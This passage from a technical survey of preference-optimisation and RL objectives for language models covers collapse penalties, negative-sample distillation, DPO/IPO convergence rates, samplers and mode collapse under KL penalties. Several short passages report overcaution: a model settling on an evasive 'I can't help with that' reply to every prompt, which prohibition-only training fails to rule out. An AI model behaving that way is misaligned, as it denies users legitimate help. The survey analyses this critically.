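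Entropy rose sharply before the collapse, while answer length and the share of valid searches hardly changed. High entropy accompanied increasingly random text here, but good results at large $k$ in the mathematics experiments. Entropy alone is therefore not enough to distinguish useful diversity from collapse, and has to be read together with the log-probability of correct answers.

The proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty for making good answers less likely. For each token $k$, let $\Delta_k$ be the fall in its log-probability since sampling. For an action, meaning one query or reply, the penalty before averaging is

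$$\mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_k \Delta_k > 0\Big]\; \sum_k \max(0, \Delta_k)$$

The penalty applies only to answers with an advantage of zero or more. If the three tokens of an action have falls of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the total fall is 0.4. Because this total is positive, the penalty applies, and it equals 0.6, the sum of the two positive falls. If the total is negative, the action as a whole has become more likely and there is no penalty.

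Plain GRPO collapsed within 300 steps on all four models tested: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. None of them collapsed with the LLDS penalty, though the result depended on the penalty's weight. The 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model collapsed at about step 200 without LLDS and at about step 220 with a weight of 0.01. With a weight of 0.2, it trained past step 500 without collapsing.

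The next table shows the average exact-match rate across seven question-answering tests. The GRPO figures come from the best checkpoints before collapse in the original Search-R1 experiments.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 0.312 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruction-tuned | 0.336 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.350 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruction-tuned | 0.396 | 0.483 |

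A variant that weakens the penalty on the final reply brought the 3B base model to 0.440. The paper reports a gain of 45.2%, but the rise from 0.312 is 41%. This variant was also meant to encourage more searches, so its extra gain is not due only to stability.

The success of LLDS is good evidence that falling probabilities contribute to the collapse, but it does not exclude other causes. Earlier work attributed the collapse to a mismatch between the software that samples answers and the software that trains on them, and a penalty that restrains the model could also limit damage from that mismatch. PPO was comparatively stable in the same kind of task and scored 0.431 with the 7B base model, well above GRPO's 0.350. Some of the gain from LLDS therefore recovers performance that PPO had not lost.

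### Learning from a teacher's mistakes

The answers in these experiments came from the model under training. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, worked with a fixed set of answers written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Developers usually train a smaller model on the teacher's correct answers and discard the incorrect ones. Xu and colleagues kept both. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 78,000 correct solutions, then on 53,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. For the second stage they propose the loss

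$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REDI}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} + \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a solution. With $\alpha = 0$ this is SFT on the correct solutions. With $\alpha = 1$ both solutions get equal weight.

At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the version with equal weights quickly reached about 80.8% accuracy on MATH-500 and then collapsed, with accuracy and the log-probabilities of both correct and incorrect solutions dropping steeply. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and the same learning rate, the model learned about as fast without collapsing. Values of 0.5 and 0.2 lowered the best score because training became too similar to SFT, which had already levelled off.

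A lower weight on negatives improved stability more than final quality, so it mainly allows faster training. With a learning rate five times lower, the version with equal weights matched REDI's 81.7% on MATH-500. Its average over five tests was 47.7 (standard error 0.4), compared with 48.3 (standard error 0.3) for REDI.

Xu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in DPO. They reduced the learning rate as they raised $\beta$, so that all runs began with steps of about the same size.

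| $\beta$ | Learning rate | Best MATH-500 score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $10^{-6}$ | 80.9% | collapsed later |
| 0.01 | $10^{-7}$ | 80.3% | stable |
| 0.1 | $10^{-8}$ | 78.3% | stable |

With the learning rate tuned separately for each $\beta$, the best scores were 82.3% for $\beta = 0.001$ and 81.2% for $\beta = 0.01$. The larger $\beta$ restrained the model more, which made training safer but limited how much the model could improve on this task.

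REDI has no such restraint, and for any $\alpha$ above zero its loss has no lower bound, as with gradient ascent. The stable run lasted one pass over the pairs while the learning rate decayed to zero, so it does not show that training with $\alpha = 0.8$ would remain stable indefinitely.

The paper also argues that REDI preserves the model's range of solutions, but the evidence is mixed. Pass@16 rose from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, a gain of four problems out of 30, but fell from 86.7% to 81.9% on AMC23 in the comparison that started from the same SFT model.

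### Why the source changes the best weight

Zhu and colleagues got good results by giving penalties ten times the weight of rewards, while Xu and colleagues had to give them less weight than rewards. Both findings make sense once the source of the answers is taken into account. Suppose that answers come from a distribution $\mu$ and that training gives weight $a$ to correct answers and $-b$ to incorrect ones. The average update then follows

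$$(a+b)\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \mu(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) \;-\; b\sum_{y} \mu(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

If the answers come from the current model, $\mu$ equals $\pi_\theta$ and the second sum is zero, so changing the balance between $a$ and $b$ alters the noise and the size of the steps but not their average direction. If the answers come from a teacher, the second sum is gradient ascent on the whole dataset, including the correct answers, and its share of the update grows with $b$. Too much weight on penalties therefore drives the model away from everything the teacher wrote. This explains the direction of the effect, but it doesn't predict where between 0.8 and 1 training becomes unstable.

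What happens to answers outside the batch also depends on their source. Yu and colleagues treat each complete answer as one option in a softmax. The logit of answer $i$ then changes by

$$\eta\,(A_i - C\pi_i)$$

where $A_i$ is its advantage, or zero if nobody sampled it, and $C$ is the sum of all advantages in the group. In GRPO, $C$ is zero, so unsampled answers get no direct push. If penalties dominate, $C$ is negative, and the logits of unsampled answers rise in proportion to their probability. With on-policy training, the model soon samples the answers that have gained, and the checker penalises them if they are wrong. A fixed dataset offers no such correction. An incorrect answer can keep gaining probability because it never appears in the data.

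Positive examples also differ in value. The model can already produce the correct answers sampled from it, so reinforcing them makes it more reliable but can crowd out other solutions. A teacher's correct answer may contain steps that the smaller model would rarely find, so it makes sense to give such answers more weight. But the smaller model might never write a teacher's incorrect answer, so penalising that answer prevents few actual mistakes and lowers the probability of many tokens that were already unlikely.

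This fits the design of *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, which preserves the gradient on good answers but not on bad ones. The search agents are an intermediate case. Their queries come from the current model, but once the context contains several retrieved passages, the model assigns low probability to its own words, and penalties can again destabilise training.

### Other models and human preferences

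Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models and list this as a limitation. The limitation is important because NSR relies on the model to supply good alternatives. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve 96.9% of the MATH test problems within 256 attempts. A model with weaker mathematical knowledge would have fewer correct answers to receive the probability taken from wrong ones. The collapses in search agents also occurred in Qwen2.5 models, so the evidence for both the benefits and the failures comes mostly from one model family.

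Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, do test a Llama model, but they use negative answers differently. They trained a model to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers, then used these as the rejected answers in DPO. The preferred answers were correct solutions sampled from the model under training. This improved on earlier reinforcement learning for Llama3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, and the generated solutions were the only type of negative answer in the comparison that helped all three. The result shows that negative examples can be useful outside the Qwen family, but not that NSR alone would work there.

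It also complicates the account of lazy displacement, in which incorrect answers that closely resemble correct ones do the most damage. Such answers may also be the most informative, because they differ from a correct solution only at the decisive step. A method that penalises the whole answer can't use that information without penalising the valid steps too, which is the problem NTHR is designed to solve.

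The case for negative training is weaker for human preferences than for mathematics. The equality between PSR and NSR depends on every answer being either correct or incorrect. An answer to a request for advice can avoid every fault that annotators marked and still be unhelpful, so removing bad answers does not guarantee good ones. Preference labels are also relative. Zhu and colleagues point out that when training uses a reward model and subtracts the batch average, the same answer can receive a positive reward in one batch and a negative one in another. In the refusal experiments of Razin and colleagues, most pairs contained two refusals, and DPO penalised one of them although it was acceptable, whereas a checker that labelled each answer separately would have penalised neither.

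On-policy correction is also harder to obtain. A program can check thousands of new mathematics answers in every round, but people can't label new answers that fast. Developers must either reuse a fixed dataset, where strong penalties are risky, or rely on a reward model that may incorrectly score the answers that become more likely. Pass@256 matters most when something can pick out the one correct answer among 256. A chatbot user usually sees only one answer, and NSR's single-answer accuracy on MATH was slightly lower than that of PPO and GRPO.

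## How quickly the objectives converge, in theory and in practice

How an objective converges depends largely on whether its loss has a finite target. DPO's loss usually has none, so training slows down but never finishes. Some theorems guarantee much faster convergence, but only under assumptions that language models don't meet.

### One pair of answers

Suppose that annotators always prefer the same answer in a pair. Let $u$ be the gap that training has opened between the two answers:

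$$u = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The gap starts at zero, and the DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{-\beta u})$. A small gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ increases $u$ by

$$\eta\,\kappa\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta u), \qquad \kappa = \|g_w - g_l\|^2$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. To isolate the effect of the loss, hold $\kappa$ constant and let $s = \eta\kappa t$ be the total amount of training after $t$ steps. The margin $m = \beta u$ then satisfies

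$$m + e^m = 1 + \beta^2 s$$

After enough training, $e^m$ is much larger than the margin $m$, so the margin grows like $\log(\beta^2 s)$ and the loss falls like $1/(\beta^2 s)$. The gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, so no finite margin minimises the loss. NPO lowers the log-probability of bad answers at the same logarithmic rate.

Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) in 2023 to give the gap a finite target. Its loss is

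$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(u - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to the target by $1 - 2\eta\kappa$, so the distance shrinks geometrically. The table uses $\beta = \tau = 0.1$ and very small steps.

| Amount of training $s$ | DPO loss | DPO gap | IPO gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
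| 100 | 0.50 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 22 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 46 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 69 | 5.0 |

IPO stops when the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's has grown about 150-fold, while DPO keeps increasing it. IPO leads early partly because its initial gradient here is 200 times as large as DPO's. In practice, IPO would need a smaller learning rate, because its gap overshoots the target when $\eta\kappa$ exceeds ½ and diverges when $\eta\kappa$ exceeds 1.

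DPO does have a finite target if annotators disagree. When a share $p$ of them prefer the same answer, the DPO loss is lowest at

$$u = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's target is a log-ratio gap of about 22, and the model approaches it geometrically once it is close. IPO's target is $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$, which is 4 when $\tau = 0.1$. But most datasets record only one verdict per pair, so the loss is computed as if the preference were unanimous ($p = 1$).

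### What beta and the learning rate change

In DPO, a larger $\beta$ makes the gap grow faster at first but more slowly later. The gap is about $\beta s/2$ early in training and about $\log(\beta^2 s)/\beta$ much later. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the gap from 4.4 to 6.3 at $s = 100$, but reduces it from 46 to 16 at $s = 10{,}000$.

In this example, raising the learning rate tenfold has the same effect as taking ten times as many steps, provided the steps stay small. In real runs, the learning rate usually decays towards zero, so training ends with a finite gap that depends on the schedule.

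Most language-model training also uses Adam or AdamW, optimisers that divide each gradient by a running average of its recent size. This division largely cancels any constant factor in the loss, so $\beta$ mainly affects when the gradient starts to shrink. The division also partly offsets the shrinking, so the gap can grow faster than $\log t$.

### Linear and quadratic rates

With many possible answers, the choice of which pairs to compare also affects the rate. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, studied a prompt with a finite list of answers, each with its own adjustable logit. They assumed rewards between 0 and 1, labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, exact gradients, and training that starts at the reference model. They then measured how far the gap between two answers' implicit rewards $\hat r_\theta$ was from the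 gap between their true rewards, for every pair:

$$\delta(y,y') = \big[r(y) - r(y')\big] - \big[\hat r_\theta(y) - \hat r_\theta(y')\big]$$

If training compares all pairs equally often, the error after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^T$. This is linear convergence, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. A mixed sampler converges quadratically, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step. One version of this sampler uses the true rewards, and the other uses the model's own implicit rewards.

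| Steps | Uniform sampling: $0.588^T$ | Mixed, true rewards: $0.5^{2^T-1}$ | Mixed, implicit rewards: $0.611^{2^T-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.07 | $5 \times 10^{-10}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |

These figures are upper bounds, so Shi and colleagues constructed an example to show that the difference is real. It has three answers, with rewards of 0, ⅓ and 1, and uniform sampling cannot converge faster than linearly on it for any learning rate in the range they consider.

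The explanation lies in the slope of $\sigma$. A DPO update corrects an error $\delta$ in proportion to this slope, which is 0.25 for a pair with equal rewards and 0.20 for a pair with a reward gap of 1. A single learning rate therefore can't correct all pairs at once. The mixed sampler chooses pairs in proportion to the inverse of the slope, which for a reward gap $d$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(d)} = 2 + e^d + e^{-d}$$

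Uniformly chosen pairs contribute the 2, and pairs that contrast a probable high-reward answer with a probable low-reward one contribute the exponentials. All errors then shrink at the same rate, and the right learning rate cancels them except for a remainder proportional to $\delta^2$. This is the idea behind Newton's method. The change in sampling is modest, since a pair with a reward gap of 1 gets 27% more weight than a pair with equal rewards.

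Gradient noise prevents exact cancellation. Shi and colleagues prove only that the mixed samplers then reach an error of at most 14 times the noise level in about $\log(1/\text{noise})$ steps, which is again a linear rate. They give no guarantee for uniform sampling with noise and leave its rate as an open problem, so the theorems don't establish an advantage for mixed sampling in this more realistic case.

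### Better answers and repeated rounds

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, analysed online DPO in a much simpler model. An answer is a single number drawn from a normal distribution, and its reward falls with the square of its distance from the correct value. Each round solves the DPO problem exactly, and the resulting model becomes the reference for the next round. If the initial variance is $\sigma_0^2$, the error in the model's weights after $t$ rounds is

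$$w_t - w^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta + 2t\sigma_0^2}\,(w_0 - w^*)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\sigma_0^2 = 1$, the first round removes 95% of the error and ten rounds remove 99.5%. Each round multiplies the model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ before normalising them, so $t$ rounds are equivalent to one round with $\beta$ divided by $t$, and refreshing the reference gradually removes the restraint. The variance of the answers shrinks by the same factor as the error, until the model always gives the same answer.

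This $1/t$ rate cannot be compared directly with the faster-looking rates of Shi and colleagues, because the steps and targets differ. A step in their sampler theorems is one gradient update towards the optimum for a fixed $\beta$, whereas a round in the Gaussian model is a complete optimisation with unlimited data, and its target is the highest reward with no restraint.

Kim and colleagues also examined best-of-$K$ sampling, which replaces one answer in each pair with the best of $K$ samples. They estimate the curvature of the loss, since a flat loss is slow to optimise. When the model is three standard deviations from the correct answer and $K$ is large, best-of-$K$ makes the curvature about five times as large. Close to the correct answer, it reduces the curvature by at least a quarter. Better samples should therefore help most early in training. Kim and colleagues also claim that best-of-$K$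 strengthens the gradients, but they only show that it raises an upper bound on gradient size, which doesn't establish that the gradients themselves are larger.

### Assumptions that fail for language models

The number of possible answers creates the largest gap between theory and practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. Uniform sampling would produce almost only gibberish. The theorems for noisy gradients also require the noise to be small for every answer, which no batch could achieve.

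A language model also uses the same parameters for every answer, so an update on one answer can change the probabilities of others. Kim and colleagues prove that a DPO step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins more often than the model predicts, but their theorem leaves out this effect. When they made one update on a single pair, the probabilities of both answers changed as predicted, but an answer similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. After one update on a whole dataset, many preferred answers became less likely.

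Another assumption is that the data cover every answer. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of answers in the data. Kim and colleagues show that, for a model with the lowest possible loss, scaling down all of those probabilities by the same factor and moving the freed probability to any other answers leaves the loss unchanged. The loss can therefore converge fully while the model still produces bad output.

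Convergence speed also depends on the labels. With rewards between 0 and 1, the better answer wins at most 73% of the time, so every reward gap is finite and the slope of $\sigma$ stays well above zero. This is why the same DPO loss converges geometrically in the theorem but only logarithmically for the single pair with unanimous labels. Shi and colleagues point out that common implementations treat the reward margin as infinite, which puts them in the slower case.

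### Online and offline training in practice

Shi and colleagues also ran DPO on language models for three rounds, with a fixed reward model in place of human annotators. All methods used the same loss and amount of compute, so they differed mainly in the source of the answers. The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of the reference model on test prompts.

| Source of the two answers | Safe-RLHF, round 2 | Safe-RLHF, round 3 | Iterative-Prompt, round 2 | Iterative-Prompt, round 3 |
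|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model | 70.4% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current model | 71.0% | 78.3% | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.3% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 71.9% | 80.7% | 77.7% | 84.4% |

On-policy answers provided most of the improvement. On Iterative-Prompt, two rounds with the current model's answers gave an average reward of 2.04, close to the 2.10 from three rounds with the reference model's answers. The mixed sampler added 2.4 points on Safe-RLHF and 0.9 on Iterative-Prompt, but the 0.9-point gain is within the variation between seeds. Drawing one answer from each model was best on Iterative-Prompt after two rounds but not after three.

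The linear and quadratic rates can't explain the main result, because the theory treats both fully on-policy sampling and sampling from the reference model as uniform. To explain it, Shi and colleagues prove that the model's shortfall from the optimum is at most the average of $\delta(y,y')$ when $y$ comes from the optimal model and $y'$ from the current one. Errors on answers that neither model would give therefore hardly matter, and on-policy sampling avoids using comparisons on them. One weakness of the experiment, as the paper acknowledges, is that the same reward model supplied the labels and evaluated the results.

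Improving only the preferred answers gave smaller gains. Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, then replaced the preferred answers with the best of several samples according to a reward model. The resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained on the original data. Training it further on new samples raised its win rate to 58.6%, but this second stage also added more training, so the increase doesn't come from better data alone.

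Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of on-policy sampling and negative gradients in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They found that both helped, and that on-policy sampling mattered most when the best answers were unlikely under the starting model. They argue that negative gradients move probability between answers faster than imitation does.

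In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Shusheng Xu and colleagues found that PPO outperformed DPO on dialogue and code generation. They attributed part of DPO's weakness to a mismatch between the preference data and the model's own answers. PPO's success depended on choices such as large batches, normalised advantages and a slowly updated reference model.

PPO learns from new answers throughout training, and its reward model labels them without further human work, so it can extract more from a fixed set of human comparisons. But it has to generate those answers and usually trains an extra network to predict reward, so a better final score doesn't mean it trains faster. Each step of DPO on a fixed dataset takes less compute because it needs no generation during training. Online DPO falls between them because it keeps DPO's simple update but repeatedly samples and labels new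 answers. A developer short of human labels and one short of computing time could reasonably choose different methods based on the same results.

### Reusing the same comparisons

One way to save data is to take several gradient steps on each batch. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, combine DPO with PPO's clipping for this purpose. Their method, P²O, saves a copy of the model before each batch and computes the ratio $\rho$ between an answer's current probability and its probability under that copy. It replaces the DPO margin with

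$$\rho_w\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_l\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

and uses the smaller of this value and a version with both ratios clipped to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. It also adds a KL penalty. For $T$ batches with $K$ steps each, the convergence theorem bounds the average squared length of the gradient by

$$\frac{2(\mathcal{L}_0 - \mathcal{L}^*)}{\eta T K} + K\varepsilon^2G^2$$

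where $\mathcal{L}_0$ and $\mathcal{L}^*$ are the initial and lowest losses and $G$ is an upper limit on the gradient's length. The first term shrinks with more training, but the second doesn't. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the gradient becomes fairly small on average, which may happen at a poor solution. It also assumes a smooth loss, while clipping creates kinks.

The theory is a poor guide to safe settings. For $\varepsilon = 0.15$, it suggests an optimum of about seven steps per batch, but in the experiments the share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 51% with one step to 56% with three, then collapsed with five, as the KL divergence jumped above 60. Liu and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the ratios drifting outside the clipping range.

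The form of the loss may be another reason. Clipping the ratio in PPO removes the gradient because the ratio multiplies a fixed advantage, but in P²O the ratio multiplies an implicit reward that depends on the model, so the gradient doesn't vanish when the ratio reaches its limit. The argument for reusing data is also too optimistic, because it depends on repeated steps on the same pairs being nearly independent samples. More steps on the same pairs can help the model fit them but add no information about other pairs.

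The tests used models of up to 1 billion parameters, with 400 training pairs and 100 evaluation pairs from each dataset. An accuracy measured on 100 pairs has a standard error of about 5 points. On one dialogue dataset, GPT-2 scored 62% with P²O in the main results and 54.7% in the stability results. P²O did lower the KL divergence, from 1.13 with DPO to 0.87, and a variant based on KTO lowered it to 0.41. All methods made two passes over the data, but P²O took three steps per batch, so it reduces the number of comparisons needed but not the number of gradient steps. The tests also measured how well the models rank existing answers, not how well they write new ones.

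### Training only a convex part

Another approach is to change the problem so that it is easy to optimise. In *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, Feng and Pilanci (2026) freeze the language model and train a small network on its internal features to recognise preferred answers. Their method, COALA, has a convex loss, so every local minimum is also a global one.

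COALA trains in two phases. In the first, an algorithm called CRONOS fits a two-layer network, with an error that falls in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ iterations. The second phase adjusts only the last layer. The paper proves a rate of $1/k^2$ for accelerated gradient descent, but the algorithm as described uses AdamW, which the theorem doesn't cover. The usual proof of this rate also requires the loss to have a minimum at a finite distance. If the last layer can rank every training pair correctly, no such minimum exists, for the same reason as in the single-pair example.

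On an educational dialogue dataset, COALA used 17.6% as many operations as DPO for Llama-3.1-8B and 28% as many for the much smaller DistilGPT-2. The Llama model won 40.9% of length-adjusted comparisons against GPT-4 when trained with COALA and 40.7% when trained with DPO. On UltraFeedback, it won 20.6% with COALA and 18.9% with DPO. In a blind survey of 107 people, COALA's answers won most often on both datasets.

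Other results are less favourable. On MT-Bench, Mistral-7B scored 8.1 after SFT on the educational data, and both methods lowered that score, COALA to 6.9 and DPO to 6.1. For Llama trained on UltraFeedback, COALA raised the score from 5.0 to 6.1 while DPO lowered it to 3.9, which suggests that DPO was a weak baseline there.

COALA's guarantee is also limited to the scores that the trained network gives to comparisons, and doesn't cover the probabilities of whole answers. With features from the same Llama model, the first phase classified only 57.7% of UltraFeedback preferences correctly, compared with 90.4% on film reviews. Finding the best possible network on top of frozen features doesn't help if those features lack the necessary information. Feng and Pilanci acknowledge this limit and recommend the method for tasks such as concise instruction following rather than deep changes in how a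 model writes.

### Do prohibitions converge?

In *Via Negativa*, Cheng uses "convergence" in a different sense, to mean that rules shrink the set of allowed answers until nearly everything left is acceptable. "Do not generate malware" rules out some answers, and "do not fabricate citations" rules out more. Cheng argues that prohibitions can converge this way because they are separate, checkable and stable, and each new one can only shrink the set. What people prefer depends on context and on many interacting qualities, so Cheng argues that no finite set of comparisons can capture it. Comparisons can also conflict, and they only reorder the answers, so Cheng concludes that they don't converge in this sense.

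Any rule, by definition, shrinks the set of acceptable answers. Positive requirements, such as "answer the question" and "cite a source", do so just as steadily. The set can also keep shrinking forever without becoming small or good, because there are unlimited false statements and removing them one at a time still leaves unlimited more. A single rule against all falsehoods avoids that problem, but checking it requires knowing what is true.

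Evasive answers are a counterexample to the claim that any answer that isn't prohibited is acceptable. "I can't help with that" satisfies all four of Cheng's example prohibitions (on malware, invented citations, private data and contradicting established facts), and so does an empty reply. Adding "do not be unhelpful" would rule these out, but it is a positive preference in negative form and brings back the dependence on context. Cheng concedes that prohibitions may not be enough for helpfulness, creativity and tone, and relies on the model's existing ability to supply good answers. The NSR results on mathematics show that this can work for a capable model, but not that most allowed answers are good.

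A shrinking set also implies nothing about gradient training. Training against the same prohibited answer can diverge linearly under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO. IPO, which learns from a preference, converges to its target geometrically. These rates depend on the form of the loss, not on whether the label is positive or negative.

Cheng also claims that adding a prohibition never allows again what an earlier one ruled out. This holds for a list of rules but not for a trained model. A model's answers share parameters and their probabilities must sum to one, so lowering the probability of one bad answer can raise that of another that training had already suppressed.

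The comparison with preferences is also uneven, because although two annotators may disagree about a pair, the share who prefer each answer settles towards a stable value as more people judge it. Cheng's main practical example, Constitutional AI, also doesn't separate the two kinds of signal, because its reinforcement learning stage uses written principles to choose the better of two answers.

The paper proposes testing whether more capable models give shorter and denser answers and agree less often with users' false claims, but many other things could cause that pattern. A more direct test would be to train copies of one model on equal numbers of prohibitions and comparisons, using the same answers and a loss suited to each, and measure violations and helpfulness as the number of labels grows.

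## Mode collapse under each kind of objective

A model can converge smoothly in training and still give nearly the same answer every time. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the modes, or peaks, of a probability distribution. They also use the term for repetitive or meaningless text, and for a single evasive reply to many different prompts.

### Three failures and their measures

A model that has lost diversity still gives good answers, but if asked for a joke about coffee five times, it tells the same decent joke each time. A model that repeats a phrase endlessly or writes gibberish gives no good answers. A model that has settled on an evasive reply may say "I can't help with that" whether the request is for malware or a recipe.

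Most studies sample several answers to each prompt and compute one or more of these measures.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | how evenly the model spreads probability over next tokens | whether the variety is useful, since random text has high entropy |
| Distinct word sequences | variety of wording | answers that express one idea in different words |
| Semantic diversity | average distance between vectors that represent the answers' meaning | correctness, since varied mistakes raise it |
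| NLI diversity | how often answers contradict each other instead of implying each other | the difference between several viewpoints and incoherence |
| Pass@k | whether any of $k$ answers is correct | variety among the correct answers, and any task without a checker |

These measures can move in opposite directions. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared stories by the reasoning version of Olmo 3 with stories by its base model. The reasoning version's wording was more varied, with the score for distinct word sequences rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but its stories were more alike in meaning, with semantic diversity falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

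Entropy can mislead in the same way. It can be high when a model varies its synonyms but always tells the same story, and low when a single uncertain choice near the start leads to very different stories. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore separates the diversity of token predictions from that of whole outputs, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

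Detecting an evasive reply requires comparing answers to different prompts. If one model correctly solves each of 500 arithmetic problems the same way every time it is asked, and another refuses all 500, neither shows any diversity within a prompt. Pooling one answer from each prompt distinguishes the two models, because only the refusals are all alike. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) measured diversity both within and across prompts.

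Reward curves cannot replace these measures. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the reward can improve and the KL divergence can level off while a model's outputs become less varied, because each remaining answer scores well on its own.

### Why maximising reward concentrates output

As in the derivation of DPO, the optimal policy for the RLHF objective, $\pi^*$, is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. For two answers to the same prompt, this gives

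$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

Suppose only two answers are possible and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. The table shows how likely the better answer becomes.

| $\beta$ | Reward gap 0.01 | Reward gap 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 73% |
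| 0.01 | 73% | 99.995% |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | effectively 100% |

In the last cell, the better answer is about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other, although their rewards differ by only 0.1, which a reader might hardly notice. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues describe $\beta = 0.001$ as a common setting in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025). They conclude that loss of diversity is often the correct solution to the problem developers pose, so better optimisation would not prevent it.

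*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that the optimum gives every answer a probability above zero if the reference model does. The proof is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because a probability above zero can be as small as $10^{-43}$, which is too small for the answer to be sampled in practice.

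When the rewards differ, $\beta$ often decides which answer dominates, and few values keep both likely. In an example by GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer has a reward of 0.75, and a better one has a reward of 1 but is 6.7 times less likely under the reference model. At the optimum, the better answer is more likely when $\beta$ is below about 0.13, and the other is more likely above that. Each answer keeps at least a quarter of their combined probability only when $\beta$ is between about 0.08 and 0.31.

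With verifiable rewards, all correct answers usually earn the same reward, so the second term in the ratio is zero and the optimum preserves the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers. If the reference model gives one correct solution a probability of 30% and another 2%, the first remains 15 times as likely for any $\beta$. The rarer solution can still become more likely in absolute terms. If these are the only correct solutions, their probabilities are about 94% and 6% once wrong answers have nearly vanished.

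Actual training can lose more diversity than this. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of $\beta$ and several seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. But the optimum keeps the base model's ratio of ones to twos, so it can't explain the runs that settled on 2. Chance imbalances in the samples are a likelier cause, and they can also make PSR settle on one approach.

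### Forward and reverse KL

The penalty in RLHF, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the trained model's answers. The forward version, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, averages over the reference model's answers. On the usual account, reverse KL is "mode-seeking" and makes a model concentrate on one peak, while forward KL is "mass-covering" and makes it spread over all of them. Some researchers have therefore proposed forward KL to preserve diversity.

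GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this account doesn't transfer to reinforcement learning. It describes a model too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks. A model flexible enough to represent both peaks can match the target with either divergence, and a language model is much closer to this case.

The account also assumes a fixed target, but the choice of penalty changes the target itself. With the reverse penalty, maximising the objective amounts to minimising the reverse KL divergence to $\pi^*$. With the forward penalty, the optimum is instead

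$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\Lambda - r(x,y)}$$

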